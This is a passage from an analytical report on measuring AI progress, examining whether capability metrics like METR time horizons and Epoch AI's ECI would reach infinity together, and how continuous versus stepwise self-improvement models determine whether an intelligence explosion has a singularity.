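| 2 | – | cannot exceed 1 | infinite |

Contrary to the prediction, C never goes to infinity, and A does so at half the predicted time. The analyst integrated 1/C² from the starting level of 0.5 to infinity, which gives 2, but the law can hold only up to C = 1. Integrating only to that limit gives the correct date of 1. The analyst could have found the error by learning how the index was built, but not by improving the data.

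Other bounded indices give the opposite impression. For the same path, the index 1 − 1/A equals t, so it rises in a straight line to its maximum, without accelerating. An index like this reaches its ceiling on a definite date if A has a singularity, but only approaches it if A grows exponentially. Real scores seldom show which is happening. On a test with 500 questions, one wrong answer is worth 0.2 percentage points, so the test can hardly distinguish a system that errs once in ten thousand questions from one that never errs.

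The formula A/(1 + A) converts any positive measure A that goes to infinity into one that approaches 1. This creates a difficulty for Ord's distinction between coordinate singularities, which are artefacts of measurement, and *essential* ones, which are not. Because every singularity disappears on some bounded scale, mathematics alone cannot show that one is essential. We also have to consider what the measure counts. An infinite number of calculations per second would need infinitely many physical events in a second, whereas an infinite time between failures needs only an absence of failures.

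### What an infinite time horizon would establish

Ord takes an infinite METR horizon to mean perfect reliability on the benchmark's kinds of task, however long they are. This follows from the failure models above, but not from the definition of the horizon. A system that completes 70% of tasks at every length also has an infinite 50% horizon, because its success rate never drops to 50%.

Suppose that 30% of tasks at every length need some skill that a system lacks, and that it completes all the others. Its 50% horizon is infinite, but it has no 80% horizon because it doesn't achieve 80% even on the shortest tasks. Real agents show some of this all-or-nothing pattern. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) found that when an AI system attempted the same METR task several times, the attempts all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases. The figure would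 have been about 60% if the attempts had been independent, with the success rates that a standard fit predicts from human time.

Horizons at higher success rates are therefore worth checking too. In Kwa and colleagues' 2025 data, the 50% and 80% horizons doubled at almost the same pace. But Claude Opus 4.5 had a very long 50% horizon and only an average 80% one, which puzzled Ord.

The horizon could also become infinite if very long tasks stop getting harder. Nguyen and Fithian estimated how difficult each METR task was for AI and compared this with how long the task takes humans. Difficulty rose roughly with the logarithm of human time, except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it barely rose. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. They see no reason to assume in advance that longer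 tasks will follow the same relation.

Suppose a task that takes a human T hours has difficulty T/(1 + T), which approaches 1 as T grows, and an AI system's ability at time t equals t. The system's horizon is the task length at which its ability matches the difficulty, which is t/(1 − t) hours. The horizon is 9 hours at t = 0.9, 99 hours at t = 0.99 and infinite at t = 1. Ability can keep rising at the same speed after t = 1, to 1.1 and 1.2, so the singularity in this example comes entirely from using human time as the unit.

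Some contributors to online forums have argued that humans already have an infinite horizon. The scale defines a task's length as the time humans take to complete it, so humans can by definition complete tasks of any length. An AI system that matched humans at everything would get the same infinite score. On this view, a system with an infinite horizon has overcome an obstacle that current AI systems face and humans don't, but its score doesn't show whether it has abilities beyond the human level.

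This seems to conflict with METR's measurements, in which human success also falls with task length. According to Ord, it was about 50% for tasks of an hour and a half. METR usually bases a task's length on the time taken by people who succeeded at it, but individuals often fail or give up, so a randomly chosen person has a finite horizon. Only an idealised human, who always has the right expertise and never runs out of time, has an infinite one. Strictly speaking, even that horizon is finite, because a mind with B bits of memory has at most 2^B possible states and must start repeating itself within that many steps if it works alone and without outside records. This limit is so large that it has no practical bearing on whether AI could match people.

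An infinite horizon would also not show that an AI system has skills the tasks don't test. Ord mentions continual learning, creativity and the ability to learn from few examples. Another system might also solve much harder problems of the same type, or solve the same ones with far less computing power. A program could score all of METR's original tasks automatically, and the tasks involved no other agents and few limits on resources. When Kwa and colleagues read transcripts of failed attempts in early 2025, they found that agents still struggled in "messier" settings that lacked clear feedback or required them to seek out information. The time humans take may not be the right measure of difficulty for other kinds of tasks. Nguyen and Fithian cite METR's finding that it correlated only weakly with AI success on questions about videos.

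### Narrow explosions

The same problem affects measures that look much broader, such as effective compute. Effective compute is useful for almost any task, but Ord doubts that an unlimited amount of it would make current kinds of AI system good at everything. Much recent progress has come from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a system practises on problems whose answers a computer can check, such as mathematics and programming. With unlimited compute, such a system could try endless solutions and learn from those that pass. But if it writes a million business plans and there is no reliable way to tell which is best, the extra attempts help little. Performance on tasks like this could level off while effective compute went to infinity.

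Ord presents this limit as a possibility, not an established fact. Researchers could find better ways to judge work that has no answer key, and skills learned on checkable problems could carry over to that work.

Whether a broad measure follows a narrow one to infinity can depend only on how the broad measure combines its parts. Let X be skill at checkable work, which goes to infinity, and Y be skill at everything else, which stays at 1. The ordinary average, (X + Y)/2, goes to infinity with X. The lower of the two scores stays at 1, and the harmonic mean, 2XY/(X + Y), approaches 2. If X and Y are speeds, the harmonic mean is the natural choice for a project with equal amounts of the two kinds of work, because finishing half of it instantly makes the whole project only twice as fast. An index based on the ordinary average would go to infinity even though no such project had become more than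 twice as fast.

An explosion in a narrow measure could still matter a great deal. Models in which only the efficiency of AI explodes leave out the option of using the extra labour to make AI more intelligent, so Ord regards them as something like a lower bound on what might happen. This is persuasive if the systems are already good at AI research, but if they lack a skill that the research requires, a billion copies may lack it too.

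The danger does not depend on a singularity either. If AI only made AI research ten times faster, the growth curve would keep its shape, but each year would bring a decade's worth of progress. Ord worries that safety research and public understanding would not speed up as much, and that a developer a few months ahead of its rivals would have a much larger lead in capability. By contrast, he thinks an infinite time horizon would do little to speed up the research loop, because time horizon measures how long a system can keep going, not how fast it works.

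### Whether definitions of intelligence have a ceiling

One might hope to avoid narrow measures by adopting a formal definition of intelligence itself. The best-known candidate, published by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter in 2007, is bounded. They score an agent by its performance in every environment that a computer could simulate:

Υ = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(μ)

The sum runs over all environments μ. V(μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in μ, and by definition it lies between 0 and 1. Each environment has weight 2^(−K(μ)), where K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it, so simpler environments count for more. The programs are written in a code in which no complete program is the beginning of another, so by Kraft's inequality the weights add up to at most 1. Since V(μ) is also at most 1, Υ cannot exceed 1.

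Under this definition, an intelligence explosion could never reach infinity, however much computing power grew. But we can infer little from this limit about how much agents could improve. An environment that takes 100 bits to describe adds at most 2^(−100) to the score, so an agent could master vast numbers of complex environments and barely raise its score. And if Υ* is the highest score that any agent can achieve, the measure 1/(Υ* − Υ) ranks agents in the same order as Υ but goes to infinity as Υ approaches Υ*.

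The AI researcher François Chollet defines intelligence differently, as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. Ord describes this as capability per unit of input, where the inputs can include training data, computing power and built-in knowledge. This ratio can grow without any new capability. If a system needed half as much input each year to reach the same level of skill, its score would double every year. The score could go to infinity only if the input shrank toward zero or the skill had no limit.

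## Whether published AI indicators have grown at linked rates

No known formula connects the AI indicators that research organisations publish, so evidence of a link has to come from how fast each has grown. The linked-rates test first requires a scale for each indicator on which equal steps can count as equal progress. The time horizon has a true zero, so it goes on a logarithmic scale, with each doubling as one step. ECI, like an Elo rating, has an arbitrary zero, but Epoch AI intends a 10-point gain to be equally impressive anywhere on the scale, so ECI can stay as it is.

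For models that have both scores, one then divides the gain in ECI by the number of doublings in the horizon. If the ratio stays constant, ECI equals a constant plus a multiple of the logarithm of the horizon, so neither can go to infinity without the other.

The comparison has to use the same models because growth rates depend heavily on the period. In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the 50% horizon doubles every 196 days when measured from 2019, every 131 days from 2023 and every 89 days from 2024. Comparing these rates with ECI trends from other years could give very different ratios, depending on the years chosen.

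ECI and METR's time horizon are estimated in similar ways, which gives some reason to expect a constant ratio. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain, Atanasov et al., 2025) presents the method behind ECI. The method assumes that a model's score on each benchmark follows an S-shaped logistic curve as the model's capability rises, and it estimates all models' capabilities and all benchmarks' difficulties together. METR also fits a logistic curve, but uses the logarithm of task length in place of difficulty, so the natural counterpart of ECI is the logarithm of the horizon.

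### ECI points per doubling of the horizon

The table combines METR's January 2026 horizons with ECI scores that Epoch AI published from data of 1 September 2026.

| Model | 50% horizon in minutes (METR's interval) | ECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 3.5 (1.6–6.9) | 126.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 60 (32–106) | 141.8 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 101 (58–170) | 143.0 |
| o3 | 121 (74–201) | 147.1 |
| GPT-5 | 214 (117–480) | 150.0 |
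| Claude Opus 4.5 | 320 (170–729) | 150.0 |

From GPT-4 to o3, the horizon doubled 5.1 times and ECI rose by 20.9 points, or 4.1 points per doubling. From o3 to GPT-5, it doubled 0.8 times and ECI rose by 2.9 points, or 3.6 per doubling. A straight line fitted to all six models has a slope of 3.8 points per doubling, and the correlation between the two measures is 0.99.

That correlation depends a lot on GPT-4, which is far below the other models on both measures. Without GPT-4, the slope is still 3.8, but the correlation falls to 0.94. The gap between two models can also be much larger on one measure than on the other. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 have nearly the same ECI, but the horizon of Opus 4.5 is 50% longer. Opus 4 and o3 have similar horizons but differ by four ECI points.

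Both of these pairs compare a model from Anthropic with one from OpenAI. The gains are more regular within each company. OpenAI's models gained 4.0 points per doubling from GPT-4 to GPT-5, and Anthropic's gained 3.4 from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.5. The two Opus models have long horizons relative to their ECI, while o3 and GPT-5 have short ones. This would be expected if the companies concentrate on different skills, but six models are too few to establish such a pattern.

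The ratio also depends on METR's choice of tasks. The January release expanded the suite from 170 to 228 tasks, which lowered the estimated time horizon of the March 2023 version of GPT-4 from 5.4 to 3.5 minutes and raised GPT-5's from 138 to 214 minutes. With the old horizons, the same ECI scores give 5.1 points per doubling from GPT-4 to o3 and 5.3 from o3 to GPT-5, close to Epoch AI's rule of thumb at ECI's launch of roughly 5 points per doubling. The new tasks lowered the ratio and changed its slight rise between the two periods into a slight fall, although the AI models were the same.

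The horizons changed again in March 2026, when METR corrected a mistake in its regularisation, the part of a fit that discourages extreme values. The correction cut recent models' values by up to 20%, according to the change log in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. If it lowered GPT-5's value by the full 20% and left o3's unchanged, the ratio between them would be 5.9 instead of 3.6. If it lowered both by the same percentage, the ratio wouldn't change.

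ECI scores also change, because Epoch AI re-estimates all of them whenever it adds results. Gemini 3 Pro scores 153.99 in Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* and 153.06 in the September 2026 data, a difference of about a third of the gap between o3 and GPT-5. A small step between two neighbouring models is therefore weak evidence of whether the ratio is constant. The long step from GPT-4 is more informative, but it gives only an average.

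### What the link would imply for an infinite horizon

If the ratio of 3.8 points per doubling held forever, an infinite horizon on a finite date would require an infinite ECI on the same date. The index has no maximum, so its definition doesn't rule this out.

ECI would have to bend sharply upwards, though. If the horizon follows the hyperbola K/(t* − t), it doubles each time the remaining time halves. ECI then rises at these speeds:

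| Time left until t* | ECI points per year |
|---|---|
| 12 months | 5.5 |
| 6 months | 11 |
| 3 months | 22 |
| 1 month | 66 |

The total gain over those eleven months is only about 14 points, so the bend would be much easier to see in ECI's rate of increase than in its level.

So far, ECI has not followed such a curve. Epoch AI fits a straight line, rising 14 points a year, to the record-setting reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering. These models run from o1-mini, at 136.6 in September 2024, to Claude Fable 5, at 162.5 in June 2026. If ECI kept to this line and the ratio stayed at 3.8, the horizon would grow exponentially, with no singularity. It would double every 99 days, which is close to METR's 89 days.

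The other possibility is that the link breaks. If the first doubling of the horizon added 3.8 ECI points and each later doubling added 10% fewer than the one before, all the doublings together would add only 38 points. At 14 points a year, ECI would gain those 38 points in 2.7 years, and the horizon would pass every finite length by then. ECI would grow linearly throughout and could continue at the same rate afterwards.

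The scores in the table do not rule this out. The ratio was 3.8 from GPT-4 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 3.4 from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.5. A 10% decline per doubling would have lowered it further, to about 2.7. But Epoch AI's 90% interval for GPT-4 runs from 120.8 to 130.1, and that uncertainty alone means the earlier ratio could be anywhere from 2.9 to 5.1.

Linear growth in ECI is therefore evidence against a singularity in the horizon only to the extent that the link between the two measures is reliable. An infinite horizon on METR's tasks would also not prove that ECI had gone to infinity, for the reasons already given about perfect reliability and tasks that stop getting harder.

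### METR's measurement ceiling

METR can no longer supply the data on the strongest models that would normally settle whether the ratio is falling. Its suite has about 230 tasks, which take humans from one second to more than 20 hours. None takes over 30 hours, according to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026). Task selection alone often makes time horizon estimates uncertain by a factor of two in either direction, which is one doubling, or about 4 ECI points.

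Long tasks are the weakest part of the suite. When METR enlarged it in January 2026, the number of tasks of 8 hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR had timed humans on only 5 of the 31 and relied on estimates for the rest. The extra tasks still lowered the upper end of the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times.

In May 2026, METR announced a 16-hour limit on reliable measurements, which corresponds to an ECI of about 157 on the straight line through the six models. The highest ECI passed that level in March 2026, when GPT-5.4 Pro scored 158.6. If the link has held since then, the leading models are beyond the range in which METR can test the link.

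ECI has no fixed ceiling, but it is also becoming less precise for the strongest models. Epoch AI's 90% interval is 3.2 points wide for o3 and 6.4 points wide for Claude Fable 5. A benchmark cannot distinguish between strong models if they all score near 100%, so the index continually needs harder ones. It currently uses 59 benchmarks and covers 264 models.

### Whether the indicators sped up together

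If the ratio is constant, ECI equals a constant plus a fixed multiple of the logarithm of the horizon, so ECI and that logarithm must also speed up by the same factor at the same time. One can check this without matching individual models.

Epoch AI analyzed progress up to late 2025 and found that ECI growth accelerated by 90% in April 2024 and growth in METR's horizon accelerated by 40% in October 2024. If these figures are right, ECI gained about 36% more points per doubling of the horizon after both accelerations than before either. But the figures come from separate fits to noisy series, and the dates of the accelerations are hard to estimate.

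A later analysis, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), gives better support for the link. It compared four indicators: ECI, the logarithm of METR's horizon, an index built from mathematics benchmarks, and another built from WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. It fitted several kinds of curve to each indicator and checked how well each curve predicted later models. Two separate straight lines best described the first three indicators, with reasoning models jumping ahead and then improving two to three times as fast as other models. The September 2026 slopes for ECI were 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 for the rest, a ratio within that range.

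A single straight line fitted the WeirdML index best, showing no acceleration. If WeirdML did not accelerate, its link to the other three indices changed around 2024, when the same gain on WeirdML began to go with a larger gain on ECI. Epoch AI suggests that the test conditions could be responsible. WeirdML gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, a setting that developers have not focused on in reinforcement learning. The analysis could also easily have missed an acceleration, because it had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models.

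The three indicators that sped up together are also not very independent, because they are concentrated in programming and mathematics. Explosive growth limited to a few fields would be most likely there. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers can't be checked automatically.

### Horizons on other tasks

*WeirdML Time Horizons* converts WeirdML results into time horizons, so they can also be compared directly with METR's. The horizon doubles every 4.8 months, with an interval of 3.8 to 5.8 months, and rises from 24 minutes for GPT-4 to about 38 hours for Claude Opus 4.6.

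GPT-5's WeirdML horizon is 14.5 hours, about four times METR's estimate, but a constant multiple wouldn't affect the linked-rates test. Between GPT-4 and GPT-5, METR's horizon doubled 5.9 times and WeirdML's doubled 5.2 times, so each 1% rise in METR's horizon went with a rise of roughly 0.9% in WeirdML's. The comparison uses GPT-4 versions released three months apart. The interval for GPT-4 on WeirdML runs from 4 to 51 minutes, so the true number of WeirdML doublings could be from about four to eight.

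METR has also estimated horizons in other domains and reports similar exponential trends at very different levels. It expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to span several orders of magnitude. If the horizon for some kind of office work is a hundredth of the horizon for software, and both double every four months, the ratio between them stays constant and office work is only about 27 months behind. Even if the software horizon doubled every four months and the office-work horizon every eight, the office-work horizon would be proportional to the square root of the software horizon, and the two would still be similar in Ord's sense.

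Under singular growth, a fixed delay of 27 months between the two measures would put their singularity dates 27 months apart, as in the earlier example of a company's released systems, whereas a fixed ratio would give them the same date. But while growth is exponential, the data cannot distinguish a fixed delay from a fixed ratio.

METR also found that agents performed substantially worse when it judged their work as a whole than when it scored the work automatically. Rising automatic scores could therefore overstate progress towards usable work, but a gap at one point in time doesn't show whether the two measures grow at different rates.

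### A common factor in benchmark scores

Linked growth would be more plausible if one underlying ability determined how well models do on everything. Models that do well on one benchmark do tend to do well on others. Epoch AI measured this across 17 benchmarks using rank correlations, which are 1 when two benchmarks rank their shared models identically and about 0 when the rankings are unrelated. The median correlation was 0.73. It was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories.

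Some of this agreement comes from progress over time. Almost any benchmark will rank a model from 2025 above one from 2019, so benchmarks that cover many years of models tend to have high correlations. METR's horizon is one of these, with results from GPT-2 XL to Claude Opus 4.5. Many pairs of benchmarks also have few models in common, and Epoch AI did not choose those models at random. The median correlation between ECI and individual benchmarks is higher, at 0.90, partly because ECI uses those benchmarks as inputs.

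Even a perfect rank correlation would not show that two measures go to infinity together. For example, as A goes to infinity, the index A/(1 + A) stays below 1, yet its rank correlation with A is exactly 1. Ranks discard the sizes of the gaps between values, and the linked-rates test depends on those sizes.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports that a single dimension, which Epoch AI treats as general capability, captures much of the variation in benchmark scores. Anthropic's Claude models stand out on a weaker second dimension, in a way that matches the company's apparent priorities, though Epoch AI acknowledges that this dimension is not very statistically significant.

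The article then distinguishes two possibilities: general capability is "deep" if one underlying ability governs performance on many tasks, and "contingent" if scores rise together for some other reason, such as developers working on many skills at once. Both could produce the same correlations today but very different results in an explosion. If the common factor is deep and goes to infinity, many skills should reach their limits. If the correlations reflect developers' priorities, other skills could lag when AI systems concentrate on improving their own code.

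The second dimension is evidence for the contingent view, since a company seems able to shift its models' strengths on purpose. But the evidence is limited because most of the variation is still along the first dimension.

### Meek and mighty metrics

The choice of measure also affects comparisons between developers. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) compares a frontier developer, whose spending on training compute grows exponentially, with one whose budget stays fixed. Better chips and algorithms make effective compute grow exponentially for both, but it grows faster for the frontier developer. The paper examines whether the gap in performance eventually closes.

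Let P(C) be the performance that comes from effective compute C. It must be smooth and must never fall as C rises. Both developers start from the same compute C0, which the frontier developer multiplies by b each year and the other by a smaller factor a. Fogelson and colleagues call the metric P *meek* if

P(b^t C0) − P(a^t C0) → 0 as t → ∞

for every b > a > 1 and every C0. The name refers to "the meek shall inherit the earth": on such a metric, developers with small budgets catch up in the end. If the gap does not vanish, the metric is *mighty*.

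Every metric with an upper limit is meek because both developers approach the same limit. An unbounded metric can also be meek if it grows slowly enough. Under a condition that rules out irregular growth, such a metric is meek exactly when P(C)/log(log C) goes to zero.

The double logarithm marks the boundary because of what it does to exponential growth. The first logarithm turns each developer's compute into a straight line with its own slope, and the ratio of the two lines approaches log b/log a. The second logarithm turns that ratio into a constant difference. With the growth rates that Fogelson and colleagues use, a is about 3.8 and b about 11.4 per year, and the gaps behave as follows:

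| Metric P(C) | Upper limit? | Gap in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 − 1/C | yes | vanishes |
| √(log log C) | no | vanishes |
| log log C | no | settles at 0.60 |
| log C | no | grows by 1.1 a year |
| C^0.1 | no | grows exponentially |

ECI would go to infinity together with log C if it keeps rising linearly with the logarithm of compute, as Ho and colleagues' results suggest it has so far. The percentage score on any single benchmark in the index would stay finite because it can't exceed 100%.

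METR's figures show how this can produce opposite conclusions from the same progress. In a stylised calculation, Fogelson and colleagues start both developers at GPT-4 in March 2023. They let the frontier horizon double every seven months and let the other developer follow the same path at 55% of the speed. A logistic curve then gives each developer's success rate on tasks of a fixed length. Their formulas give these values:

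| Years after GPT-4 | Frontier horizon | Fixed-budget horizon | Frontier success on one-hour tasks | Fixed-budget success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.1 hours | 22 minutes | 51% | 29% |
| 4 | 11 hours | 1.3 hours | 89% | 56% |
| 8 | 1,300 hours | 18 hours | 99.8% | 92% |
| 12 | 150,000 hours | 250 hours | over 99.9% | 99% |

Between years 4 and 8, the gap in horizon grows from about 10 hours to 1,300, while the gap in success on one-hour tasks shrinks from 33 percentage points to 7. An analyst could use the first gap to argue that the leader is pulling away, or the second to argue that its rival is catching up. Fogelson and colleagues point out that claims about the US-China gap can have the same problem.

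The right metric depends on what someone needs. Fogelson and colleagues describe two software engineers who use AI agents. One checks the agent's code every few hours and wants as few mistakes as possible in each interval, so a fixed-budget model eventually works about as well as a frontier one. The other wants to hand over the longest possible task and will always prefer the frontier model. Chess already resembles the first engineer's case. Any cheap smartphone can beat the world champion, so even if engines keep getting stronger, the extra strength makes no difference to someone playing against humans.

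They also assume, as in Ord's half-life model, that each step of a task has the same small chance of failing, which makes the horizon roughly proportional to one divided by the error rate. The error rate usually falls as a power of compute, so exponential growth in compute should produce exponential growth in the horizon.

This argument correctly predicts the shape of the growth but not its speed. Using a well-known scaling law for language models, Fogelson and colleagues estimate that halving the error rate takes about 90 times as much training compute. With compute growing 11.4-fold a year, that increase takes nearly two years, so the horizon should also take nearly two years to double. METR has measured doubling times between three and seven months. Most of the growth must therefore come from something other than the effect of compute on basic prediction errors, perhaps reinforcement learning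 or longer reasoning at the time of use. As a result, the same power law may not describe how horizons respond to compute in future.

The gap on a meek metric closes only in the long run, and it normally widens first. In the table above, it is larger after four years than after two. This delay could itself matter for policy. Export controls on chips can maintain a lead indefinitely on a mighty metric, but on a meek one they only delay a rival from catching up. If a dangerous capability requires only that a model cross a fixed threshold, developers with small budgets will eventually cross it too.

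Fogelson and colleagues assume that compute grows exponentially and show that their classification also holds if it grows as a power of time. Neither kind of growth has a singularity. If the frontier developer's effective compute went to infinity at t* and its rival's did not, the frontier developer's score would go to infinity on every metric without an upper limit, including √(log log C), which is meek under exponential growth. The gap between the two developers at t* would be finite only on metrics with an upper limit.

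## Testing self-improvement models that advance in steps

The comparisons so far covered how other measures would behave, taking the growth of A as given. Whether A itself could go to infinity depends on how AI research produces better AI. Recent models often describe that process with an equation from growth economics, in which progress is continuous. But developers build AI systems one after another, and a singularity is much harder to get in a model that includes this.

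### The continuous feedback law

The economist Charles Jones introduced the equation in 1995 to describe technology in general:

dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β)

A is the level of technology, L is the amount of research labour and δ is its productivity. The exponent λ is the return to research labour, which is below 1 if twice as many researchers achieve less than twice as much, for instance because they duplicate one another's work. The exponent β measures how fast ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides by A gives a percentage growth rate of δL^λ/A^β. If L stays fixed, this rate falls as A rises, so a constant number of researchers can't sustain even exponential growth.

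AI software is unusual because better software can supply more researchers. Let A be its computational efficiency, and suppose that AI systems do all the research using a fixed amount of computing power C. If the software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so L = CA. As Ord shows, substituting this into Jones's equation gives

dA/dt = δC^λ A^(1+λ−β)

This is the power law with p = 1 + λ − β. It has a singularity when p > 1, or equivalently when λ > β. This condition is the same as r > 1, where r = λ/β is the *returns ratio*.

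In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), the research group Forethought explains r as the number of times software doubles when the total research behind it doubles. Its toy model starts with one AI researcher who writes one paper a month. The first two papers double the software's efficiency, so the chips can then run two researchers. If each doubling takes three times as many papers as the last (r = 0.63), the second takes six papers and the third takes 18. The doublings then last 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress keeps slowing. If each doubling takes only 1.5 times as many papers as the last (r = 1.71), the doublings last 2 months, 1.5 months, 1.125 months and so on, and the infinite series adds up to 8 months.

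Software can improve quickly even in a fizzle. With r = 0.7 and a first doubling that takes one month, it improves about 30-fold in ten months. Under the equation, progress also never stops completely, however hard ideas become to find. Ord regards this as a by-product of using power laws.

In the second version of the toy model, a researcher always needs a month to write a paper, but the fourth doubling takes only 0.84 months. By the 41st doubling, 1.1 trillion researchers write 22 million papers in 53 seconds, so about 50,000 of them must share the month of work on each paper. If researchers could not divide a paper between them, every doubling from the fourth onwards would take a month, and growth would be exponential even though r is still 1.71.

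### Steps of a fixed length

Many feedback loops advance in steps. If a microphone is 30 metres from the loudspeaker it feeds, sound takes about a tenth of a second to travel between them, so the volume rises in steps of that length. These steps are short enough for a continuous equation to describe the result well, but in AI research one cycle of the loop may take months or years.

The stepwise version of dA/dt = f(A) is

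A(n+1) = A(n) + f(A(n))

where A(n) is the capability after n trips. If every trip takes the same time, no function f can produce a singularity. Only a finite number of trips fit before any date, and each of them adds a finite amount.

Take dA/dt = A², starting from A = 1, which has its singularity at t = 1. Now suppose that A changes only every 0.1 units of time, and that each step adds 0.1A², the amount that A would gain by growing at its current speed throughout the step. A goes from 1 to 1.1, then to 1.221, and is only 6.1 at t = 1. Shorter steps bring it closer to the continuous solution:

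| Length of each step | A at t = 1 |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 6.1 |
| 0.01 | 30 |
| 0.001 | 193 |
| continuous growth | infinite |

A singularity requires infinitely many rounds of compounding in a finite time. Any fixed step length, however short, rules this out.

Growth in steps can still be enormous. With steps of 0.1, A is about 16,000 at t = 1.5 and 5.6 × 10^103 at t = 2. Once A is large, each step roughly squares it, doubling its number of digits, so growth is doubly exponential. If f(A) = e^A, each step adds another level to a tower of exponentials.

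Continuous models produce super-exponential growth without a singularity only for a narrow range of laws, such as A log A. With fixed steps, every law in which f(A)/A rises without limit produces this kind of growth. Ord therefore considers it the default outcome for self-improving AI. Kurzweil preferred the A log A law and believed that doubly exponential growth was already visible in long-run data on technology. With fixed steps, an ordinary power law with p = 2 produces doubly exponential growth.

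### When the steps get shorter

Better AI could also make the next trip round the loop faster. Let T(n) be the *generation time* of trip n, meaning the calendar time it takes. Ord's theorem says that a stepwise model has a singularity exactly when both of these conditions hold:

- the generation times T(1) + T(2) + T(3) + … have a finite sum
- A(n) grows without bound as n increases.

To prove it, suppose first that both conditions hold, and call the sum t*. For any level of A, say one million, some trip takes A past it. That trip ends before t*, because infinitely many more trips follow it before t*. So A passes every finite level before t*.

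There is no singularity if either condition fails. If the sum is infinite, only finitely many trips end before any given date, so A is still finite on that date. If A(n) has an upper limit, A never exceeds it, even after infinitely many trips.

Ord calls the first condition the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher whose paradoxes involve infinitely many steps in a finite time. Two of Ord's examples show that meeting one condition by a wide margin doesn't make up for narrowly failing the other.

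In the first model, trip n takes 1/n units of time and multiplies A by 2^A. Starting from A = 1, four trips increase A to 2, 8, 2,048 and then about 10^620 by t = 2.1. But the total time for all the trips, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, is infinite, so there is no singularity.

In the second case, trip n takes 1/n^1.01 units of time and adds 1/n to A. All the trips together take about 100.6 units of time, but the sum of their gains is infinite. So A goes to infinity at t ≈ 100.6, although it gains only about 14 in the first million trips.

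Generation times that shrink as 1/n would be very hard to distinguish by observation from times that shrink as 1/n^1.01. The hundredth trip is less than 5% shorter in the second case. A million trips take 14.4 units of time in the first case and 13.5 in the second. The second process needs about 10^200 trips to get within one unit of time of its singularity. No physical process could complete that many, so the example shows only where the mathematical boundary lies.

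### Similar measures in a stepwise model

In this model, similar measures still pass or fail the test together. Generation times are lengths of calendar time, so they don't depend on the capability measure. The measure matters only for the second condition, and if two measures are similar, either both grow without bound or neither does.

For example, if each generation doubles A, ln A rises by 0.69 per generation. A and ln A both grow without bound, so if the generation times have a finite sum, both go to infinity on the date given by that sum. The index A/(1 + A) describes the same AI systems and generation times, but it approaches 1, so it fails the second condition.

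The theorem also adds generation length to Chalmers's argument about G and H, which used only the number of generations. If G rises by 10% per generation and H loosely tracks it in Chalmers's formal sense, both satisfy the second condition. Whether either has a singularity then depends only on the generation times.

Delays between measures can also shrink in these models. Suppose the company in the earlier example always releases its previous generation instead of waiting a fixed time. The delay then shrinks along with the generation time, and the released systems also go to infinity at t*.

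### Solomonoff's four years

The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described a loop with shrinking steps in 1985. Moore's law is the trend by which computing speeds double at regular intervals. Suppose that AI researchers take over the work of sustaining it, and that the first doubling takes them two years. They then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that takes six months, and so on. The total is

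2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4 years

Both conditions hold, so computing speed goes to infinity after four years.

Ord objects that Moore's law has needed ever more labour and money to keep going, and that chips have physical limits. Producing a new generation of chips also takes time, however fast its designers think. Suppose that this sets a minimum of three months:

| Months since the start | Speed without a minimum | Speed with a three-month minimum |
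|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 24 | 2 | 2 |
| 36 | 4 | 4 |
| 42 | 8 | 8 |
| 45 | 16 | 16 |
| 48 | infinite | 32 |
| 60 | – | 512 |
| 72 | – | 8,192 |

The two histories are identical for 45 months. After that, the version with a minimum grows exponentially, doubling every three months, or 16-fold a year. An observer at month 45 would have seen four doublings, each taking half as long as the one before, and couldn't tell from them whether speed was about to go to infinity or settle into exponential growth.

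In work published in 1999 and 2003, the roboticist Hans Moravec asked how quickly the machines must speed up for this kind of loop to have a singularity. If every generation takes the same amount of thinking, and generation n thinks s(n) times as fast as the first, then generation n takes time T(1)/s(n). A singularity therefore requires the sum of 1/s(n) to be finite.

A linear speed-up, s(n) = n, never produces a singularity. With a first generation of two years, it takes 83 generations to fill the first ten years and over 12,000 to fill the first twenty. A quadratic speed-up, s(n) = n², produces a singularity after only 3.3 years. This is earlier than in Solomonoff's example because the second generation is already four times as fast as the first. The exact boundary is the sequence n log n log(log n) and so on. A singularity requires the machines to speed up slightly faster than that, so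 they need not improve exponentially.

### Generation time and doubling time

Published trends in AI usually give doubling times, which mix the length of a generation with the size of its gain. If generation n takes A from A(n−1) to A(n), the doubling time is

D(n) = T(n) / log₂(A(n)/A(n−1))

A loop that doubles A every second therefore has the same doubling time as one that quadruples it every two seconds.

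Doubling time can keep falling without a singularity. In the example with steps of 0.1, A rises by a factor of about 1,600 between t = 1.5 and t = 1.6, which is 10.7 doublings and gives a doubling time of 0.0094. Over the next two steps, the doubling time falls to 0.0047 and then 0.0023. Adding 0.0094 + 0.0047 + 0.0023 + … would wrongly suggest a singularity within 0.02 units of time, because the sum includes only one doubling from each step. Each step contains twice as many doublings as the one before, so every step still takes 0.1.

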